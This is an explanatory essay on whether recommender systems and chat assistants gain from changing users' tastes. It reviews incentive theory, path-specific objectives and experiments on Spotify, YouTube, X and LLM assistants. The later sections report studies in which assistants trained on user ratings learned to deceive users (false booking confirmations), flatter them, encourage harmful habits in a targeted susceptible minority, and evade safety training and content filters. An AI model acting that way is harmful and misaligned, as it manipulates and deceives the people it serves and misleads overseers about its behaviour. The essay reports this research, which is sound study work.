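A recommender can benefit from influencing a user in a single step. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that knows whether a viewer prefers comedy or drama. It can also offer addictive videos, which he watches whatever his tastes. If it scores 1 whenever he watches, matching his taste and always showing addictive videos score equally well. If it guessed his taste correctly only 90% of the time, matching would score 0.9 on average and addictive videos would still score 1, so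 even a perfectly myopic learner would choose them.

A company can also lengthen the horizon without noticing, by changing what a myopic learner predicts. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos to maximise watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a system on a measure like this leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, if the predictions are accurate enough. Suppose the measure is clicks over a session of ten recommendations, and the current system recommends item A except for an occasional item B.

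1. The first retrained model learns from the log that users who have already seen B click on it 80% of the time, so it shows them more of it. It still starts new users on A, because ten showings of A bring 6 clicks, while one B followed by nine As brings 0.4 + 5.4 = 5.8.
2. In the next log, users who see B once go on to see more of it, so starting with B brings 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.6 clicks. The second retrained model therefore starts new users on B.

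Each model only predicted a number for the item it was about to show and did not plan a sequence. Carroll and colleagues add that poor estimates, changing conditions and later filtering of the ranked list could weaken the effect on a real platform, and that nobody has studied by how much. Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can also lengthen the horizon.

### Fixed logs

Training on a fixed log stops the learner from experimenting on users, but the log may already contain the results of an experiment. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly learn from logs or from simulated users fitted to logs. In both cases the reward is based on clicks, which reflect users' tastes at the time, so a click counts in full even if the user's tastes had already changed.

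Suppose a log includes 10,000 people who saw B twice in a row and clicked on it 40% of the time at first and 80% the second time. A long-horizon learner could work out from these records that showing B raises later clicks, without having shown anything to anyone itself. If nobody in the log saw B twice, the learner would have no direct evidence of the gain. A fixed log therefore protects users mainly from kinds of influence that no earlier system tried. That protection lasts only until the company deploys the new model and adds its results to the log.

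### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal definition of the incentive that the other proposals try to remove. Let U be the system's total score, X something in the world, such as a user's tastes, and d a decision that the system could make. Write U(X_d) for the score if X alone takes the value that d would give it, while everything else follows from the system's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the system observes,

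E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

In the two-item example, the best long-horizon policy shows B. If the system still showed B but the user's tastes developed as if it had shown A, later showings would bring at most 0.6 clicks instead of 0.8. The system has an instrumental control incentive on her tastes because changing them alone changes the score.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that the test Kasirzadeh and Evans applied to recommenders is correct. The test checks for a path of arrows from the decision through X to the score, and some choice of numbers creates the incentive if and only if such a path exists. The diagram therefore shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

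They propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, an approach Kasirzadeh and Evans also considered. The model has to predict what the original user would click on. One way to do this is to train it on how people respond to posts offered individually.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact (2020)* explains that an incentive to control one thing can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. If the training data came from sessions in which an inflammatory post made people click more on the posts after it, the model would predict many clicks for that sequence. A recommender that chose posts to maximize predicted clicks would then inflame users, even though its diagram has no path through their opinions.

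Updating the model to keep up with people's new interests creates a similar problem. If the company updates it with clicks from users whose tastes the recommender has already changed, today's recommendations affect tomorrow's rewards, and the incentive returns.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat the frozen preference model as one case of a more general method. They divide the system's surroundings into a robust state and a delicate state. Something is delicate if it is both

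- subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it,
- manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm.

A designer may have no right to rank users' political beliefs, and a system that gained from changing them could do damage. The cost of bandwidth doesn't raise this problem, because a designer can put a price on it.

The method scores each possible action as if it had not affected the delicate state:

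1. Choose a default action, ā, and a policy, π, for later steps.
2. Forecast how the delicate state, Z, would develop after the default action. Call this forecast Z_ā.
3. For each action a, calculate the total reward if a has all its usual effects except those on Z, which follows the forecast.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

The score of a is the expected value of U(a, π, Z_ā). The forecast doesn't depend on a, so no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the score. By the path test, this removes the instrumental control incentive on that state.

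Suppose a recommender has three recommendations left and treats the user's tastes as delicate. Its default is to show A, which does not change her tastes, and at later steps it shows whichever item she is more likely to click.

| Shown now | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6 |

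An ordinary long-horizon learner shows B. The path-specific calculation still counts B's 0.4 clicks now, but assumes the user's tastes are what they would have been after A. This removes B's later gain, so the recommender shows A. Other effects of a recommendation still count. If A also made the user more likely to return tomorrow, the score would include those visits, unless the designers had also classed her loyalty as delicate.

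Farquhar and colleagues use a small test to show that such a system can still adapt to changes it didn't seek. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If a random error makes it push the person in, it then takes the short path.

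For a recommender, this means that if a friend gets the user interested in B, the system can start showing her B. It would also do so if one of its own experiments had caused the change. A method that updates its model of the user at every step never rewards the system for her next change, but it does let the system benefit from past ones.

### The news simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news readers. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, and changed only the score by which the outer loop selects networks. The networks themselves still learned from readers' clicks. The experiment compared three forecasts of interests:

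- fixed at their starting values
- simulated under random recommendations
- moved by a simple rule that slightly strengthens each reader's favourite interest at every step

Over 100 runs, all three forecasts led to less drift in interests by the end of training than the ordinary outer loop, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated forecast did slightly better than the other two. As intended, loyalty changed as much as before. Context swapping reduced drift early on but increased it by the end.

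Interests still drifted considerably, because the simulation's rules cause drift even under random recommendations. The method removed only the extra drift that selection had caused. The test also favoured the method, since the program could look up each simulated reader's interests and replace them with the forecast.

### What the designers would need to know

To estimate all this, a real platform would need a causal diagram of what affects what, some way to observe tastes, and a forecast of how those tastes would develop after the default action. It would also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

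Randomised experiments can't measure the path-specific score beyond a single time step. Suppose that reading an article changes a user's politics and also makes her less likely to open a similar article tomorrow, because she already knows the story. The score should include the effect of knowing the story but not the effect of her new politics. To measure it, an experimenter would need a user who knows the story but has the politics she would have had without reading the article. A simulation can create such a user, but with real people the platform has to add assumptions that it can't fully check.

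### Changing users without an incentive

A recommender with no incentive to change users can still change them. Suppose item C averages 0.7 clicks each time it is shown and also makes the user's political views more extreme. Its path-specific total over three steps is 2.1, the highest available, so the recommender shows it, just as it would if the user's views couldn't change.

Ward and colleagues offer a test that separates intended effects from side effects. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, but not if her car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. By this test,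 the recommender doesn't intend to radicalise the user with item C, even though she ends up with more extreme views.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically amid influences from many directions. But stability is hard to prove, and one counterexample is enough to disprove it. The second view of this research, that feedback loops narrow users even without an incentive, implies that users' tastes are often unstable.

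Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that counts side effects. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's tastes develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The recommender that shows item C has such an incentive by this definition but not by Everitt and colleagues'. A company that says its system has "no incentive to change users" should therefore say which definition it means.

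Rewarding a system for satisfying the tastes a person started with can lead it to prevent those tastes from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone play a cooking game. At first, the player enjoys only serving dishes. If she put an onion in a pot, she would begin to enjoy that too, and the team would score more points. But a robot rewarded according to her original preferences would do best by blocking her way to the onions. A recommender with a similar objective might hide a subject from a user because she would come to love it.

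A path-specific recommender has no incentive to block such a change or to help her discover the subject, because it calculates as if her tastes will follow the forecast whatever it does.

### Earlier, later and unsteered tastes

Any method that judges recommendations by a person's tastes has to specify which tastes. To compare the options, Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ to the state s and action a of a standard reinforcement-learning problem. It represents the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects her judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change both s and θ. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

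Suppose a video site could build a year of recommendations for a user, Mara, around one of four subjects. The table gives invented ratings for each.

| Who rates the subject | Celebrity news | Science | Conspiracy theories | Cookery lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at the start | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mara after a year without steering | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Mara after a year of that subject | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

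Celebrity news is the best choice when judged by the user's initial tastes. Choosing it respects what she wants today, but the system keeps serving it after she would have lost interest. Judging by initial tastes doesn't always protect a person from change either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial tastes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy. Asking people again from time to time may not help, since someone the system has kept in one state may ask to remain in it.

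If we judge by the tastes Mara would have without steering, science is best. This standard lets her grow as she would have anyway, but it rules out the cookery lessons, which would have changed her in ways she wouldn't have changed by herself. It also fails the would-be poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the system, so his unsteered tastes are the same as his initial ones.

Conspiracy theories and cookery lessons both score 9 when judged by her later tastes. Many people would call the first manipulation and the second education, but the numbers don't distinguish them. Judging by later tastes also gives a system the most freedom to influence people. In the earlier example, exposing Bob to conspiracy theories becomes worthwhile only after more than two steps if each step is judged by his tastes at the time. If only his final tastes count, one step is enough, because Bob,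 once converted, approves of everything that converted him.

Adding up the ratings a person gives at each moment can even override a preference that never changes. In another example, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She always prefers being left alone by 5. But over three steps, her ratings total 15 if she is left alone throughout, and 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 if she is influenced twice and then left alone.

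Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Tastes that rate each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those of the moment | rewards moving people to tastes that give high ratings |
| Final | those at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | those at the start | can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | can't improve on that development |
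| Constrained real-time | those of the moment, if their development stays the same as without the system | may allow only inaction |
| Myopic | those of the moment, one step at a time | allows clickbait |
| Privileged | one set that the designers choose | someone has to choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could reach | may allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of tastes the person could come to have. If several policies pass, it excludes any policy if another is better according to some of those tastes and equally good according to the rest. The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either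 career. But the rule gives a veto to versions of a person who would exist only if the system created them. For example, Mara would become a conspiracy theorist only if the system steered her, but that version of her could block a change that every other version would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They use small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail on a platform. They also decided for themselves which outcomes were undesirable, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree. But they assumed that the system had accurate information about the person's tastes and how those tastes would change. A real system would have to estimate both, so its designers would have to choose between unwanted influence and excessive caution with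 less information.

The two cautious objectives never led to an outcome that Carroll and colleagues marked as clearly bad, but mostly because the system did nothing. It was inactive in all five examples under the constrained objective and in four under ParetoUD. *Constructive Alignment* caps how far preferences may shift, which would leave more room to act, but someone still has to choose the baseline policy from which the shift is measured.

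Inaction is hard to define for a recommender because a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues define inaction as showing the news that other users have voted up, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. A platform could instead use random posts or the newest ones. Whichever default it chose, the rule would count that default's influence on users as natural.

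## What experiments on real platforms and chat assistants show

A study of real people can test whether recommendations change what people do, whether they change what people like or believe, or whether the learning system scored better because it caused such a change. If a listener plays whatever is at the top of her screen, the recommendations have affected her behaviour but not necessarily her tastes, because she may play something else as soon as the screen changes. If she comes to prefer the recommended music and looks for it elsewhere, her tastes have changed. That change improves the recommender's score only if her new tastes are easier to predict or satisfy than her old ones.

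Large experiments leave little doubt that recommendations change users' behaviour. The evidence on whether they also change tastes and beliefs is mixed, and researchers have mostly used simulated users to test whether the learning system benefits from such changes.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019 Spotify began a two-week trial with 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the ten based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age bracket and country.

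Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report that personalisation raised podcast plays by 28.9%. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Personalisation also narrowed what each listener played. Holtz and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who plays only one category of podcast and rises as their listening spreads across categories. Someone who splits their plays equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69, while someone who plays 80% comedy and 20% sport scores 0.50. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. The listeners in the two groups weren't directly comparable, because personalisation led more people to listen. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect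 on people who would have listened either way, and found that personalisation lowered entropy for them too.

Listeners meanwhile became less like each other, with the measure of diversity between users rising by 6.0% relative to a comparison group that saw a popularity list. The apparent conflict with simulations in which recommenders made users' choices more alike may partly come from this comparison, because popularity ranking made randomly paired users most alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Spotify also computed the recommendations once, before the trial, and never updated them, so the trial had no feedback loop and can't test the effect of retraining.

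The personalised group also played 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app that the trial hadn't touched, and their listening there was 3.3% less diverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that listeners found shows they liked on the shelf and often went back to them through their library or a search, because the app hid the shelf as soon as they played or followed a podcast.

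After the trial, Spotify came close to giving both groups the same recommendations, which is a better test of whether tastes had changed. Holtz and colleagues followed the groups for another eleven weeks, during which both saw podcasts on the home screen equally often. The differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting change of taste, at least after two weeks of exposure. The later weeks are weaker evidence because Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, which would have made the groups more alike anyway.

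The trial also does not show whether narrower listening would benefit a platform. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020), in which users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. A learner trained on long-term subscriptions would be rewarded for broadening tastes if diversity causes people to stay, but not if loyal users simply explore more.

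### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube, because outside researchers can't alter YouTube's own recommender. They filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations collected from YouTube. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the simulation of users with fixed tastes.

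In three of the four studies, participants answered a survey and returned a week later to watch videos. Each person started with an assigned video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and one took the other side. For the other group, the split was two and two. The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme material. It assigned some people to a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and others to a sequence that stayed at one level.

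The four studies had 8,883 participants, who made more than 31,000 decisions to watch, like, dislike or save a video. The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had no substantial effect on opinions about the policies, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media.

The survey could detect some changes of opinion, since the assigned first video affected the attitudes of people with moderate views. The null result is therefore less likely to be due only to a crude survey. Choosing from a slanted list may have too little effect on what a person sees, because someone who wants to watch the other side can still find it among the four options.

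Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes and averaged 23, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. They add that earlier versions of YouTube's recommender may have radicalised people.

Observational studies cover longer periods but cannot easily separate the recommender's influence from the user's choices. Liu and colleagues describe browsing records in which people often reached radical videos through links on other sites, and survey data in which viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. These patterns suggest that many viewers had such tastes beforehand, though a recommender could have first introduced them to the channels.

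Other researchers audit YouTube with automated accounts that imitate viewers. In one audit, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, accounts with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too. Automated accounts have no tastes, so the audit can't show how people respond to the recommendations.

### Switching X's feed on and off

The clearest evidence that a working recommender changes opinions comes from X. In 2023 its users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and ranked them all. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

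About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed, so the algorithmic feed was new to them. The others already used the algorithmic feed, and half of them had to switch to the chronological one. The table compares each group that switched with similar users who didn't. The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.1 is a tenth of the typical spread between people.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
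|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change.

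Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and users who were new to it began to follow such accounts. To measure the effect of those choices alone, the researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who hadn't. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to receive much of the same material.

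During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, engagement fell and the political content of the feeds changed, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) also found no polarising effect. Lasting effects of the algorithm may explain the null result in the chronological feed experiment. If the algorithm had already changed people in a lasting way, removing it would leave the change in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. Such an experiment is least able to detect lasting changes, which are the ones a long-horizon learner would benefit from most.

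The comparison on X has a weakness too, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held, but they could not match people on traits such as a desire for control.

The experiment doesn't show that X's recommender gained from the change in opinions. Engagement rose, but posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so people may have used X more because the posts were more appealing. The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Existing users may have reacted to them more, or the company may have wanted to promote them. Either would produce the observed effects without any system having learned that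 changing users increases its reward.

### Slow drift and small minorities

Even a slow change in people's politics or taste can matter. Suppose a recommender shifts people's opinions by 0.005 standard deviations a week, or 0.035 over seven weeks. In the X experiment, the combined measure of political attitudes had a margin of error of about 0.085 for people who switched the algorithm on, so a shift of 0.035 would have been too small to distinguish from chance. At the same rate, the shift would reach 0.52 after two years, four times the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found.

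This calculation assumes that the weekly shifts add up. If they fade, as the Spotify effects did, a long trial might find no larger an effect than a short one. Deeper political identities may also take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues, according to an account of the X study by the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works.

Longer trials have problems too. About 18% of the people who completed the first survey in the X study didn't complete the last one, and the platform could have changed its algorithm at any time without telling the researchers. Most participants in any such trial have also used recommenders for years, so if most of the drift happens in the first months of use, the trial will miss it however long it lasts.

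Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If recommendations moved 1% of users by two standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The YouTube studies had fewer than 9,000 in total. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube paper, notes that academic experiments in general can detect only effects above a certain size.

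The experiments could have missed an effect on a small share of users, which on a large platform can still be many people. About 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, according to *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* (Paul), so an effect limited to one user in a thousand would reach about 247,000 of them. This calculation isn't evidence that such a group exists.

### Chat assistants trained on simulated approval

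A learner might also gain from a susceptible minority by treating them differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with chat assistants in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Chat assistants are language models that companies train further on people's ratings of their replies. Paid raters traditionally supply these ratings, but Williams and colleagues studied what happens if users supply them, for example through a thumbs-up button.

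They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated a cycle:

1. The assistant talks to simulated users, whose situations another language model has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
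4. Training makes the assistant more likely to reply as it did in the first set and less likely to reply as it did in the second.

The table shows the four settings and what the assistant learned in each.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wants support for a harmful habit | to encourage the habit |
| Booking | wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | to claim success or talk the user out of booking |
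| Advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the risks, so more users tried it |
| Politics | expresses an opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked whether she could take medicine from work to sell. The assistant praised the plan and advised her how to avoid getting caught. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

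At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting prefer sound advice, so that only 2% still rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The assistant could see a short profile of each user, which described that 2% as gullible or dependent on the therapist. It learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to treat the others properly.

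A system can raise its average rating by giving harmful replies only to users who rate them highly. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone the harmful reply changes the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88. Giving it only to the susceptible users raises the average by 0.06. The gain is very small, but no other user's rating falls, so optimizing the average rating does not discourage targeting.

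An assistant can learn to single out susceptible users from a cue that doesn't describe their weakness. When these users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue, the assistant learned to use that difference, and did so faster than with the word "gullible". In another test, half the users were susceptible but all of them started with identical information, so the assistant had to work out their type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users. It also misjudged some of the other users and behaved harmfully in 20% of conversations with them, though they would never have rewarded such replies.

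### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every cycle, but it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

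Standard tests for flattery and offensive language barely detected the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored no worse than the original. These tests use general questions, which lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer would need to inspect conversations of the kind used in training. Outsiders generally can't inspect such conversations.

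The main objection to these results is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made their simulated users reward bad replies. Sceptics raise the same objection to simulated recommender users. The researchers also describe parts of the setup as unrealistic. In the advice setting, for instance, harmful actions always turned out well for the user in the short run. They reply that real users need not resemble the simulated ones on average, because a small susceptible minority is enough for the effect to occur. That makes the result more plausible, but the size of the minority remains unknown.

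### Changing the rating or changing the rater

An assistant can raise its ratings without changing what users want or value. If it falsely reports a successful booking, the user rates it highly because she believes the booking went through. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which the system alters the user's preferences or values so that she rates things differently.

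An assistant can game a user's ratings and also change the user. Suppose she would rate an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 8. An assistant that switches from honesty to flattery gains one point by gaming her ratings. If months of flattery then lead her to rate the same flattering reply 9 and the honest one 5, the second point comes from changing her. A developer could separate these effects by asking people to rate the same set of replies before and after a long period of use.

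The assistants in these experiments mostly learned to game user feedback. They came closest to changing the user in the advice setting, where the assistant persuaded people to do something that affected their later ratings. But the effect lasted only for the rest of a two-reply conversation. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results show that assistants can learn to manipulate users even with a very short horizon, but provide no evidence that a longer horizon makes them more manipulative.

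Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that provides some evidence of gaming with real people. Training on human feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions, and the models received better evaluations than their answers deserved. The misleading answers influenced the evaluators' judgements but may have left their standards unchanged.

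### Flattery and real users

Experiments show that people can like a flattering assistant more even as it makes their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. Some participants read a hypothetical exchange, and others chatted with an assistant live. Those with a flattering assistant trusted it 6% to 9% more, depending on the study and the kind of trust, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

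The assistant may not have earned its higher ratings by changing people's minds. People may have liked the flattery itself and become more confident as a side effect. Researchers could test this by changing participants' confidence some other way and checking whether they then rated the same assistant more highly. A stated intention to return is also weaker evidence than actually returning.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar preference but no clear change in opinions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions: one to put accuracy above agreement, two to flatter to different degrees, and one that left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-focused version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

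In one study, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. It was also more likely than the ordinary version to leave them less confident in their opinions. But which version they used had no significant effect on how often they changed those opinions. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

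These results suggest that training on user ratings would favor a model less accurate than the accurate version, but they don't suggest that it would favor one more flattering than the ordinary version, because users rated the ordinary and flattering versions about equally. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so more flattery may have had little room to raise its ratings.

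Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, so they could have missed moderate effects on opinions. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which flattering political conversations did make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The topic may also matter, since a person may be easier to sway about a quarrel in which only she knows the facts than about plastic bags. Counting how often people change their opinions would also miss someone who already agreed with a policy and came to support it more strongly.

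In all these flattery experiments, the researchers decided how the assistant would behave, so none of the assistants learned to flatter by discovering that it worked on these people. The experiments therefore help to establish what behavior people would rate highly. Williams and colleagues show that an assistant can learn such behavior through training when simulated users supply the rewards.

### The comparison nobody has made

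Some companies already train on feedback from live use. Williams and colleagues cite published accounts, including an interview with the head of Replika, an AI companion app. But such training doesn't necessarily involve a long horizon. A thumbs-up rewards a single reply immediately, whereas a score based on whether the user is still subscribed six months later would reward an assistant for making the user dependent on it.

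None of these studies measured whether a learner on a real platform did better because it had changed its users' tastes. A company could test this by training one recommender on immediate clicks and another on clicks over several months, and assigning each to a random group of users. After a long trial, it would show both groups the same recommendations. Suppose the long-horizon group clicked on 50% of items during the trial and the other group on 44%, a gap of 6 points. If they then clicked on 42% and 40% of the shared recommendations, the remaining gap of 2 points would suggest that about a third of the long-horizon recommender's advantage came from changes in its users.

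The same trial could test whether users had become more predictable, which none of the studies measured either. The company would train the same kind of forecasting model on each group's choices from the shared recommendations and compare the two models' accuracy. If it also recorded what users said they wanted at the start, it could check whether the people who changed most had asked for something else.
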